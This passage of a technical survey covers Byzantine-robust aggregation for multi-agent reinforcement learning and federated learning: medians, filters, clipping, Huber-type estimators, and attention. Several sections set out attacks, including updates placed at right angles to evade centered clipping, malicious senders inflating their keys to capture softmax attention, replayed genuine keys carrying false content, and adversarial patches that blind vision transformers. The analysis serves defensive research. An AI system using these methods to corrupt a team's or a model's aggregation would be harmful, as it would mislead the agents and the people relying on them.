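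With too few messages, the filter can report an attack when there is none. Suppose all nine teammates are honest and the 64 entries in their messages vary independently with variance 1. Nine points differ from their average in at most eight directions, so all the measured variance, about 57 in total, falls in those eight. On average, each shows a variance of about 7, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A widely used formula sets the threshold at 2.0 in this case, so the filter would raise a false alarm.

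Raising the threshold avoids these false alarms but also lets real attacks through. If two malicious teammates shift every entry by 0.75, the variance in the direction of their shift is also about 7, which is no higher than the variance of nine honest messages in an average direction. Their shift still moves the plain average by 1.3.

*Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) gives a bound that separates the two parts of the problem. With N inputs, a corrupted share ε, total variance V, largest variance σ² in any one direction and failure probability δ, its estimator has an error of at most

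$$c\left(\sqrt{\frac{V}{N}}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where c is a constant. The attacker affects only the last term, which depends on the variance in one direction, while ordinary sampling error depends on the total variance. For nine messages of 64 entries, two of them malicious, the first term is 2.7 and the last is 0.5, before multiplying by c. Even a perfect defense against the attacker would leave most of the uncertainty about the true mean.

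Some evidence suggests that filters can be adapted. Anderson and Phillips added a term of √(d/n) to the threshold, which is negligible when messages greatly outnumber entries but equals 2.7 here. Several filters then came close to the average of the honest inputs even with fewer inputs than dimensions, and they improved on the plain mean for embeddings from language and image models. The gains were reliable only when the honest data looked roughly normally distributed. Results were less encouraging in an experiment closer to teammate messages. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) studied networks in which each node combines embeddings from its neighbors while an attacker adds false neighbors. High-dimensional estimators removed few of the false neighbors, and Geisler and colleagues suspect this was because each node had too few inputs.

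*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proposes a rule that needs no threshold. The rule checks every group of n − f messages and averages the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. With nine messages and f = 2, there are only 36 groups to check. But seven messages are still too few to estimate variance reliably when each has 64 entries. Even if all seven are honest, they show a variance of about 9 in each of six directions by chance alone, so a group that contains a slightly shifted message may look no worse.

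### An aggregate that no message resembles

Coordinate-wise rules have a different fault when the meaning of a message depends on several entries together. Suppose three honest teammates each choose a different symbol from a set of three and send it as a one-hot vector, so the messages are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has two zeros and a single 1, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). This vector lies outside the convex hull of the messages, because the entries of every point in the hull add up to 1. A policy trained with averages would never have received it.

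The median guarantees only that each entry lies between the smallest and largest honest values of that entry. These limits define a box that can be much bigger than the convex hull of the honest messages, and the difference grows with message length. The hull of nine messages with 64 entries each has at most eight dimensions, so a median that takes its entries from different senders will usually fall outside it.

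The geometric median and the medoid avoid this. For the three one-hot messages, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean, and the medoid is one of the three messages. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) notes that the geometric median always lies in the hull of its inputs. Those inputs include the malicious messages, so the output can still fall outside the hull of the honest ones.

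### Rotating the axes changes the median

The coordinate-wise median also depends on the axes used to describe the messages. The earlier position reports (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 4) have a median of (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same positions have coordinates (0, 0), (3.54, −2.12) and (3.54, 2.12), and their median is (3.54, 0). In the original axes, that is (2.5, 2.5), more than two units from the first median.

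For positions on a map, a designer can choose sensible axes. A learned embedding may have no natural ones. If the encoder's last step and the policy's first step are both linear and the aggregator is the mean, a designer can rotate every message and undo the rotation inside the policy without changing any action. Two teams could therefore behave identically with the mean and differently once a median replaces it. (An encoder that applies a non-linear function to each entry separately does give its axes some meaning.)

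Rotation doesn't affect the geometric median or the medoid, because it leaves all distances unchanged. Geisler and colleagues point out that the soft-medoid also has this property, and that its output always lies in the hull of its inputs. They recommend it for neural networks partly because it is smooth and therefore easy to train through.

Coordinate-wise rules have an advantage when errors affect individual entries rather than whole messages. If a faulty radio link corrupts a different entry in each of nine messages, every entry still has eight good values, so the median is safe. The medoid has to return one of the nine damaged messages. In *Phocas*, Xie and colleagues proved that any rule that returns one of its inputs fails against such errors. They also ran a test with 20 workers, flipping bits in one worker's value for each of the first 1,000 parameters. The trimmed mean and a variant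 of it withstood the errors, but Krum did not.

### Shorter and discrete messages

Shorter messages limit how far an attacker can shift the aggregate. Going from 64 independent entries to four lowers the factor √d from 8 to 2. In Yin and colleagues' rates, the median's error due to the attacker, α√d, is smaller than the filter's √α when d is below 1/α. With two of nine senders malicious, this holds for messages of at most four entries. But cutting entries helps only if it removes directions in which an attacker could hide a shift that affects the policy. Removing entries that merely repeat others doesn't help, because the honest messages already varied in few directions.

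Discrete messages prevent small shifts, because a receiver can reject anything that isn't a valid symbol. The receiver can also count votes instead of taking medians. If four teammates send the first symbol, three the second and two the third, the coordinate-wise median is again the zero vector, while a vote selects the first symbol. Two malicious teammates can still decide a close vote, and a lone scout's warning is always outvoted. Long strings of symbols bring back the original problem. If each message is 64 yes-or-no symbols and the receiver takes a majority on each, two malicious teammates can reverse every position where the honest ones split four to three.

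## Clipping messages and down-weighting outliers

The median and the trimmed mean select values by rank. A receiver can instead keep every message and limit how much each one affects the result. It can shorten long messages, shorten each message's difference from a reference point, or give a message less weight the farther it lies from the center. These methods differ in their influence function, which describes how much the output shifts as one message changes and the others stay fixed. For the plain mean, the influence function is a straight line, so a single message can shift the output without limit.

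### Limiting a message's length

Norm clipping shortens every message longer than a threshold τ to length τ, then averages:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i\rVert}\right) m_i .$$

A message's influence on the average grows in proportion to its length until the length reaches τ, and stays constant after that. If no honest message is longer than τ, clipping doesn't change the honest messages and puts each malicious one within 2τ of the honest average. With f malicious messages out of n, the average is then off by at most 2fτ/n.

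In the running example, clipping at a threshold of 6 turns both reports of 100 into 6, and the average is 5.22. But clipping limits a message's distance from zero, which may be far from the honest messages. If the nine numbers are positions along a road, the attackers can report −100 instead. Clipping turns each of those reports into −6, and the average drops to 2.56.

Norm clipping still limits the damage when half or more of the senders are malicious. If four teammates report 4.9, 5.1, 100 and 100, the median is 52.55, while clipping each report at 6 and then averaging gives 5.5. A federated server that samples a few devices per round can draw a malicious majority by chance. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that uses such rounds to push the model back to its starting point. In a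 digit-recognition test with 20 participants, five of them malicious, the median and the geometric median withstood this attack only when training also used clipping.

Norm clipping fails when the useful part of a message is its direction. Suppose each teammate sends an arrow of length 1 that points where it thinks the receiver should go. Four honest teammates point east and three point west, so the honest average points east. If two malicious teammates also point west, the average of all nine arrows points west. No threshold helps, because all nine arrows have the same length and clipping shortens them equally.

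### Limiting the distance from a reference point

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centered clipping, which measures distance from a reference point v instead of from zero. Starting from $v_0$, the receiver repeats the step

$$v_{l+1} = v_l + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v_l)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v_l\rVert}\right).$$

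The influence function has the same shape as for norm clipping, but it is centered on v. A message contributes at most τ/n to one step, however far away it lies. In the running example, one step from a reference of 5.0 gives 5.22 with τ = 1 and 5.07 with τ = 0.3. The 5.07 result is slightly closer to the honest average than the median's 5.1.

Their theorem assumes that the honest messages are independent draws from one distribution, that two of them have an expected squared distance of at most ρ², and that the malicious share δ = f/n is at most 0.1. With a suitable threshold, after l steps,

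$$\mathbb{E}\lVert v_l-\bar m_H\rVert^2 \;\le\; (9.7\,\delta)^l\cdot 3\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_0-\bar m_H\rVert^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

The first term is the remaining error from the starting point, and it shrinks with every step. The second does not shrink with more steps, but it is zero when nobody is malicious. According to *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026), centered clipping was the first rule to satisfy a bound of this kind. The median, the geometric median and Krum later did so with the help of bucketing.

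The theorem guarantees very little for small teams. One malicious teammate among nine exceeds its limit of 0.1 on the malicious fraction. With one among ten, the permanent term is 400ρ², which allows an error of about 28 honest standard deviations. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, and the rule does far better in practice.

In one of their tests without attackers, each successive digit was half as common as the one before, and the median, the geometric median and Krum again learned only the most common digits. Centered clipping was not limited in this way, because a gradient from a rare digit still affects the result even when it is far from the others.

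Clipping also preserves part of a lone scout's warning, for the same reason. If eight teammates send 0, the scout sends 1 and the reference is 0, then τ = 0.5 gives an aggregate of 0.06, compared with 0.11 for the mean and 0 for the median. The proof that every rule with a finite κ must return 0 here doesn't apply to centered clipping with a fixed threshold. That rule has no finite κ, since two liars can shift its output by 2τ/9 even when all the honest messages are identical. Preserving the scout's signal therefore means letting each liar shift the aggregate by the same amount.

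### Which reference point?

A bad reference can make the result very inaccurate. If the receiver starts from the plain mean of 26.1 with τ = 1, seven reports contribute −1 and two contribute +1, so one step only reaches 25.6. It would take 36 steps to come within 1 of the nearest honest report.

The table shows the result of one step with τ = 1 for three possible references. Two malicious teammates report 100 in every scene. In the second scene, the object has just moved from 5 to 9. In the third, it is still at 5, but the receiver is looking at a different object at 20.

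| Reference point | Steady scene (correct: 5) | Object has moved (correct: 9) | Receiver looks elsewhere (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous aggregate (5.0) | 5.22 | 6.00 | 5.22 |
| Receiver's own report (4.8, 8.8 and 20) | 5.18 | 9.18 | 19.44 |
| Median of the nine reports | 5.24 | 9.24 | 5.24 |

Karimireddy and colleagues use the previous aggregate as the reference by default. This suits training, where each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients that changes slowly from round to round. An acting agent's surroundings can change within one time step, and then the rule clips every honest message and the output lags behind. An attacker can also pull the reference away from the honest messages over many steps.

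Using the receiver's own message as the center avoids both problems, since no attacker writes it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* does this for workers that train without a server and average their models with those of their neighbors. In one test without attackers, a single link joined two groups of workers, one with the digits 0 to 4 and the other with 5 to 9. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the workers at the link discarded the other group's model as an outlier, and accuracy stayed at 50%. Clipping trained the models as well as plain averaging did.

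Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, also center the clipping on the receiver. If malicious neighbors have a combined weight of w in the receiver's average, they can shift it by at most wτ, whatever they send. The researchers prove that clipping between honest agents never changes the average over all honest agents. When agent A shortens its difference from B, B shortens its difference from A by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two corrections cancel. This requires equal weights in both directions and the same τ for every agent. Combined with a scheme that randomly drops distrusted links, their method beat the trimmed mean by up to 4.3 percentage points on digit recognition under stealthy attacks.

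Those agents are all moving toward the same solution, so their honest messages eventually stop being clipped. If teammates watch different rooms, a receiver that centers on its own message keeps clipping the information it lacks, as in the last column of the table. Centering on its own message also causes a problem when messages are long. With 64 independent entries, two honest messages lie about 1.4 times as far from each other as from their common mean. To leave most honest messages intact, the receiver therefore needs a threshold about 1.4 times as large as if it centered on that mean, which lets attackers' messages differ from the center by 1.4 times as much before they are clipped.

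The median did well in all three scenes, but clipping around it retains some of its faults. With five reports of +1 and four of −1, one clipping step with τ = 1 gives 0.56. This is closer to the mean of 0.11 than the median of 1 is, but the output still jumps to −0.56 if one teammate switches from +1 to −1. However, clipping around the median keeps some of the scout's warning, which the median alone would discard.

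### Weights that fall with distance

An M-estimator finds the center by minimizing a total penalty, $\sum_i \varphi(\lVert m_i - v\rVert)$. If φ is the squared distance, the center is the mean. If it is the plain distance, the center is the geometric median. The Huber penalty is quadratic up to τ and grows in a straight line beyond it:

$$\varphi(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & r\le\tau,\\ \tau r-\tau^2/2 & r>\tau.\end{cases}$$

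Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, applied this penalty to whole vectors of updates.

The usual way to find the minimum is iterative reweighting. The receiver starts from a guess, gives each message the weight $w_i=\varphi'(r_i)/r_i$, where $r_i$ is its distance from the guess, and takes the weighted average as the next guess. A message's pull is its distance times its weight, so a weight that falls as $1/r$ makes the pull constant. If the weight falls faster, the pull shrinks with distance, and statisticians call the penalty redescending. Designers can also build these weights into attention. The table leaves out constant factors.

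| Penalty | Weight at distance r | Pull as a message moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (mean) | 1 | Grows without limit |
| Plain distance (geometric median) | 1/r | The same at every distance |
| Huber | min(1, τ/r) | Grows up to distance τ, then stays constant |
| Minimax concave (redescending) | max(0, 1/r − 1/γ) | Largest close to the center, zero from distance γ |
| Truncated quadratic (redescending) | 1 up to τ, then 0 | Grows up to distance τ, then drops to zero |

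In the running example, take the Huber penalty with τ = 1 and start from the mean, 26.1. The honest reports are about 21.1 away and get weights of about 0.047. The reports of 100 are 73.9 away and get 0.0135. The next guess is

$$\frac{7(0.047)(5.0)+2(0.0135)(100)}{7(0.047)+2(0.0135)}\approx 12.2 ,$$

using unrounded weights. Further steps give 7.2 and 5.6, and the guesses settle at 5.29.

Centered clipping with τ = 1 eventually settles at 5.29 too. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) explains that each clipping step is a gradient step on the Huber penalty, and *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent. However, they agree only after converging. From the same start, one clipping step reached 25.6 and one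 reweighting step reached 12.2, because reweighting divides by the total weight instead of by n. The choice between them therefore matters when a receiver has time for only one or two steps.

### A threshold the receiver can compute

A small τ cuts into honest messages, and a large one gives malicious senders more pull. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) derives the threshold that best balances the two errors in the analysis of ClippedGossip. With equal weights it is

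$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{1}{f}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert m_i-v\rVert^2},$$

or about 0.37 in the running example with a reference of 5.0. But the sum covers only the honest messages, which the receiver cannot identify. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls this a major problem because the method is very sensitive to the threshold.

Studies disagree about how sensitive training is to the clipping threshold τ. Karimireddy and colleagues got good accuracy with thresholds from 0.1 to 1,000, without momentum and with similar data at every worker. Özfatura and colleagues used heavy momentum and different data at each worker. They found that τ = 0.1 prevented learning even without attackers, and that thresholds of 10 or more made training more likely to diverge.

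A receiver can estimate τ from the messages it receives. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* bases the estimate on the closest neighbors, which worked well in tests but is not covered by the proof. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes removing the farthest neighbors before clipping the others. Attackers can target such an estimate because, as *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2024) notes, their messages can influence the threshold.

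Gaucher and colleagues found a rule that limits this influence. At each step, τ is the distance from the current center to the 2f-th farthest message, and the center moves by the sum of the clipped differences divided by n − f. At least f of the 2f farthest messages are honest. Clipping takes some pull away from them and leaves each malicious message with a pull of at most τ. Together, these two errors are no larger than the total distance of those honest messages from the center, so honest distances alone limit the error. After enough steps, the robustness coefficient approaches

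$$\kappa = \frac{2f}{n-3f} .$$

For nine messages, two of them malicious, this coefficient is 1.33, compared with 3.36 for the trimmed mean and a minimum of 0.4 for any rule. With three malicious messages, the denominator is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, while the trimmed mean still has a coefficient of 12. Wang and colleagues prove a coefficient for Huber that stays finite until half of the messages are malicious. However, it is 5.27 for two malicious messages out of nine, and Huber's threshold depends on the unknown honest average.

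In the running example, the four reports farthest from a center of 26.1 are the two false ones and the reports of 4.7 and 4.8. After clipping, their pulls cancel. The other five reports average 5.1, and the center closes five sevenths of the gap to 5.1 at every step, so the rule reaches the same answer as the trimmed mean. Clipping also erases the scout's warning. If the center is 0 and eight teammates send 0, the fourth-farthest message is at distance 0, so τ is 0 and the scout has no pull.

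### A bias that grows with the number of outliers

The Huber penalty caps each outlier's pull on the result but never removes it, so the bias grows with the number of outliers. With τ = 1, two distant false reports shift the result by 2/7 from the average of seven honest reports, and three shift it by 3/7. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, argue that this bias explains why several defenses built on absolute distances do well against weak attacks but all collapse as attacks get stronger.

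One study tested networks that classify each node of a graph by combining features from linked nodes, while an attacker adds or removes links. It used the minimax concave penalty, which gives zero weight to a neighbor beyond distance γ. On a citation network, this penalty and a plain distance penalty both gave 84.0% accuracy without an attack. When the attacker knew the defense and could change twice as many links as the target node had, accuracy was 69.3% with the minimax concave penalty and 14.0% with plain distance. A network that ignored all neighbors scored 72.6%, so against an attack this strong, even the best way to combine neighbors was slightly worse than ignoring them.

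The attackers also adapted to the new penalty by choosing links between nodes with similar features, whose messages keep their weight. Wang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they used the truncated quadratic in federated learning. They trained a digit classifier with 20 participants who held different mixes of digits. Seven of the participants were malicious. When the attackers reversed their gradients, accuracy was 9.8% with Huber and 95.4% with the truncated quadratic. Under the stealthy attack from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy was 94.3% with Huber and 91.5% with the truncated quadratic.

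Redescending penalties also need a good starting point. In the running example, the truncated quadratic with τ = 1 returns exactly 5.0 if it starts from the median. If it starts from the mean of 26.1, no report is within 1 of the estimate, so every weight is zero and the estimate never moves. If it starts from 100, it stays there, because only the two false reports have nonzero weight. When teammates see different things, a redescending penalty can also discard the most informative message. A scout's report that is farther from the estimate than the cutoff has no influence, whereas Huber with a fixed τ would still give it a little.

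### An attack at right angles to the reference

Clipping limits a message's distance from the reference but not its direction. Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this. They observed that earlier attacks placed false updates near the current honest average, while centered clipping measures distance from the previous aggregate. Clipping therefore often shortened the false updates, which made the defense look stronger than it was. An attacker who knows the previous aggregate can instead place a false update within τ of it, and clipping then leaves the update unchanged.

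Their attacker takes a fixed vector, removes the part parallel to a target close to the previous aggregate, and adds the rest to that aggregate. The change is therefore almost at right angles to the reference. Suppose the reference and all seven honest messages are (1, 0), and τ is 1. If two malicious senders push straight backward by sending (0, 0), the aggregate becomes (0.78, 0), which is shorter but points the same way. If they send (1, 1) instead, the aggregate shifts by the same distance but becomes (1, 0.22), which points about 13 degrees off course.

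The attack is also hard to detect by angle. In one measurement, false updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the reference (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), while honest updates averaged only 0.3. A filter that removed updates with unusual directions would have discarded honest updates first.

In tests with 25 participants, five of them malicious, the attack lowered accuracy under centered clipping by nearly 35% on color photographs in ten classes and by 40% on photographs in a hundred. These figures are for heavy momentum, which Karimireddy and colleagues had recommended as protection. On pictures of clothing, a simpler task, the loss was 5% to 7%. A receiver that acts once on each aggregate would be turned only once, though a white-box attacker could choose the direction.

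Özfatura and colleagues' fix, sequential centered clipping, makes the reference harder to predict. The server sorts updates by their cosine similarity to the reference and divides the sorted list into clusters. It forms each group by drawing one update at random from each cluster, so similar updates, including those of colluding attackers, tend to end up in different groups. It averages the first group, clips that average around the reference, and uses the result as the reference for the next group. With moderate momentum, accuracy on color photographs was nearly as high as without attackers.

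This repair works less well for a small team. A group's average can move the reference by a full τ, whereas one message in the original rule can move the output by at most τ/n per step. Suppose the receiver in the running example splits its nine reports into three groups, with τ = 1 and a starting reference of 5.0. If the two reports of 100 fall in different groups, each raises the reference by 1, and the honest group can lower it by at most 1. The output is about 6 or 7, depending on the order of the groups, compared with 5.22 under ordinary centered clipping.

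## How one sender can capture a receiver's attention

Clipping and M-estimation limit how far a message's content can shift the result. Attention is also vulnerable through its weights, because a TarMAC sender produces the key that helps set its own weight.

### The content channel and the weight channel

Suppose a receiver gets ten messages, one of them malicious. Let v be the content of the malicious message, α its attention weight, and $c_H$ the aggregate that the nine honest messages would have produced alone. The malicious message shrinks all the honest weights by the same factor, so the new aggregate is

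$$c=(1-\alpha)\,c_H+\alpha v, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad c-c_H=\alpha\,(v-c_H).$$

The error is the product of v and α, and the attacker can change both v (the content channel) and α (the weight channel). Under averaging, α is fixed at 1/10, so the attacker can use only the content channel.

An attacker who can send any value v hardly needs to manipulate its attention weight. The weight becomes important when something limits v, such as clipping or the attacker's wish to stay hidden. Suppose honest reports range from 4.7 to 5.3 and average 5.0. One false report of 5.3 among ten moves the plain average to only 5.03, but with a weight close to 1 it moves the aggregate almost to 5.3. Attention also weakens much of the guarantee that norm clipping provides. With one malicious message among ten, clipping limits the error of a plain average to 0.2τ, but under attention the limit is 2ατ, which can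 approach 2τ.

### The arithmetic of softmax

Softmax is the name of the step in which attention turns match scores into weights. If the nine honest messages all have score 0 and the malicious one has score s, then

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+9}.$$

For the last column of the table, we assume that the honest reports average 5 and that the attacker sends 10, the largest value the channel can carry.

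| Score of the false message | Its weight | Weight of each honest message | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 5.50 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 5.6% | 7.50 |
| 3 | 69% | 3.4% | 8.45 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.6% | 9.71 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.03% | 9.98 |

The attacker hasn't altered any honest message, but because the weights must add up to 1, a score of 5 leaves the nine honest messages together with less than 6% of the weight. *TarMAC-Sigmoid*, a variant in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), instead gives each message its own weight between 0 and 1. An attacker can then use its key to raise its own message's weight, but not to lower anyone else's. The variant was introduced because TarMAC sometimes trained badly, not in response to an attack.

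Adding honest teammates gives only weak protection under softmax. To get half the weight, the attacker needs a score of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 against nine honest messages and ln 99 ≈ 4.6 against 99. Under averaging, going from nine honest messages to 99 would cut the attacker's share from 10% to 1%. Tu and colleagues observed this dilution as more vehicles joined a network that averages messages, but an attacker could largely undo it under attention.

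An attacker can also use its weight to suppress another sender's message. Suppose a scout reports a hazard as 1 and its key has a score of 3, while the other nine senders report 0 with a score of 0. The scout has 69% of the weight, so the aggregate is 0.69. If one of the nine is malicious and raises its score to 8, the aggregate falls below 0.01. The malicious sender still reports 0, as the eight honest ones do, so no check on content would detect the attack.

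Robust rules that act on content can even make capture worse if they keep the attention weights. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProTransformer* that attention returns the vector z that minimizes $\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2$, where $a_j$ is the weight of message j, and they replace the square with penalties that grow more slowly. With plain distance as the penalty, the result is a weighted geometric median. If one message has more than half the weight, the median equals that message, because moving away from it increases its weighted distance by more than it can reduce the weighted distances to all the others. In the table's example with a score of 3, ordinary attention returns 8.45 and the weighted median returns 10.

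### Longer keys and better-aligned keys

The score is

$$s=\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}=\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt d},$$

where θ is the angle between the query and the key. The keys that Das and colleagues used have 16 entries, so $\sqrt d$ is 4. Take a query of length 4 and honest keys at right angles to it, which score 0. A false key of length 4 at 41 degrees to the query scores 3. If the attacker turns it to point exactly along the query, it scores 4 and gets 86% of the weight. If the attacker keeps the angle and doubles the length, it scores 6 and gets 98%.

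Any key less than 90 degrees from the query therefore gets most of the receiver's attention if it is long enough, but a long key that points away from the query gets almost none. Two malicious senders can avoid this risk without knowing anything about the receivers if one broadcasts a very long key k and the other broadcasts −k. Every query that isn't exactly at right angles to k then gives one of them a positive score.

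Such keys would be easy to notice. A more careful attacker keeps its key at an ordinary length and points it toward the receiver's query, which it has to estimate. All agents in TarMAC share the same parameters, so a hijacked teammate contains a copy of the network that computes everyone's queries. But it lacks the receiver's recurrent state, and it has to send its key one time step before the receiver forms the query.

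In some designs, the receiver computes the key itself. For example, *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* derives both the key and the value from a single vector for each message. The attacker still influences the key through that vector, but may have to give up some control over the content to get the key it wants.

### A small patch that blinds an image model

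The best evidence that this kind of capture works on trained networks comes from image recognition. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares, turns each square into a vector called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information through attention. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked such models by replacing one small part of the picture with a computed pattern, called a patch. They had full knowledge of the model and did not try to make the patch hard to notice.

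Earlier attacks had mostly missed the weight channel. They improve a patch by following the gradient of the model's error, but once softmax has pushed the weights near 0 or 1, the weights barely respond to small changes in the scores. In most of the layers that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the gradient through the weights was typically 20 or more times smaller than the gradient through the values. So they added a second objective that works on the scores before softmax:

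$$L=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_*}{\sqrt d},$$

where $k_*$ is the key of the patched token and the sum runs over all queries. They first rescaled the keys and queries to an average length of 1. Then they combined the results from all layers and attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step, each with its own queries and keys) in a way that favors the most vulnerable ones. A variant counts only the query of the class token, which the model uses to decide what the picture shows.

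The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 photographs, each with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner. The patch covered exactly one token, which is 0.5% of the smaller photographs and 0.17% of the larger ones. The last column is for the class-token variant. ViT and DeiT are two families of vision transformers. T marks the tiny models and B the larger ones.

| Model and picture width | No patch | Ordinary patch | Patch that also targets attention |
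|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, 224 pixels | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T, 224 pixels | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

ResNet50, which has no attention, fell from 80.6% to 49.0% with an ordinary patch in the same corner, and to 31.1% with the patch in the center. The ordinary patch also caused most of the damage in the table, so these results alone provide little evidence about the weight channel.

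The tests on DETR, a model that locates objects in a picture, are more informative. One version scored 54.4 out of 100 without a patch and 31.8 with an ordinary patch that covered less than 0.64% of the picture. When the patch also targeted the attention scores in the first layer, the score dropped to 2.1. It dropped just as far when the patch targeted only those scores and not the model's output. When Lovisotto and colleagues restored the original version of the one targeted token, out of at least 625, the score under the combined attack recovered to 48.9. The same repair did almost nothing against the ordinary patch. The damage from the combined attack therefore came mostly through a single token, although the swap appears to restore the token's content as well as its key.

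Training seems to create the weakness. In a simplified model of attention, a smaller change was enough to capture attention when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors had more entries, and when the inputs were not centered on zero. Off-center inputs put the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, so a key that moves toward the queries gets closer to all of them at once. In the first layer of ViT-B, training raised the largest factor by which the combined query and key matrix can stretch a vector from 0.8 to 61.

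However, the attention objective was more useful for making the classifiers wrong than for making them give one chosen wrong answer, where it brought no consistent benefit. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two objectives needed a different balance in that case.

### From image tokens to teammates

Softmax works the same way for teammates as for image tokens, but a team has far fewer members than an image has tokens. An image 224 pixels wide is split into 196 squares, so one patched token starts with about 0.5% of the weight, and full capture multiplies that by about 200. One sender among ten starts with 10% and can gain at most a factor of ten. But the sender needs a score of only 2.2 to take half the weight, while the patched token needs 5.3. A TarMAC sender also writes its key directly, whereas a patch has to produce one through pixels of limited brightness.

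Receivers with different goals are harder to capture all at once, because each forms its own query while a TarMAC sender broadcasts the same key to everyone. In the colored-shapes task, a key that suggests blue should attract the agent looking for blue and not the two looking for red. Using several attention heads could also help, since a key that captures one head may not capture the others. The receiver's own observation also reaches its recurrent state by a separate route, so even full capture doesn't blind it the way the patch blinded DETR.

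Multiple rounds of communication probably make attention capture more harmful. An agent captured in the first round computes its second message from a corrupted state, so honest teammates pass on the attacker's influence under their own keys. Extra rounds can also improve performance, however. Das and colleagues raised TarMAC's success rate on the hard version of the traffic task from 84.6% to 97.1% by letting agents exchange messages twice before each action.

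There is little direct evidence from teams. Xue and colleagues trained one malicious sender against TarMAC, and the success rate on the traffic task fell from 99.9% to 87.2% in the easy version and from 94.9% to 88.8% in the hard one, though the second drop is within the margin of error. Their attacker didn't know the receivers' parameters, and they did not separate the effect of attention weight from that of message content. Standen and colleagues used a white-box attacker, but their agents had no attention and either shared raw observations or chose from four fixed messages.

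### Can attention learn to ignore bad messages?

Some researchers regard attention as a defense, because training can teach a receiver to give useless messages little weight. This works against a sender that can't choose its key. For example, if a broken teammate's key scores −3 while the other nine score 0, its message gets about 0.5% of the weight, compared with 10% under averaging.

*Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents attention as protection against "arbitrarily faulty or malicious behavior". In the main test, three agents had to reach three landmarks, but only one agent saw the true positions and the others got inaccurate ones. When the informed agent could change during a run, the average reward was −42.5 with attention, −61.0 with unfiltered sharing of all observations, and −41.3 with ideal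 communication. When the same agent was always informed, attention gave no advantage (−40.9, compared with −40.0 for unfiltered sharing).

None of these agents was malicious. Their errors were noise that was present throughout training, and nobody adjusted it to attract attention. Geng and colleagues also put the attention in the critic, which evaluates actions during training, and not in the policy that chooses actions afterward.

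*Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) also uses attention to detect faults "automatically", but its faulty agents can no longer move, see or communicate. The researchers overwrite such an agent's observation in the critic with a special value and mark its state as "fault" in its teammates' inputs, a label that a lying agent would not carry.

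### Relevance is not honesty

During normal training, an honest encoder produces both parts of a message from the same observation. A key that suggests blue therefore comes with the location of something blue, and the receiver earns more reward by giving such messages a high weight. The receiver learns which honest messages are useful but gets no practice in spotting false ones.

A hijacked sender can pair a genuine key with a false value. For example, it can record the key it sent when it saw blue and send it again later with a false location. In TarMAC the weight doesn't depend on the value, so if the query and the other keys are the same, the lie gets the same weight as the true message would have had. The replayed key also has an ordinary length and direction. The lie does more harm when the message appears highly relevant, because the receiver relies most on messages that bear on its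 next decision. Das and colleagues found that cars in the hard traffic task drew the most attention between the first and second junctions, so a hijacked car could send the key of a car in that position.

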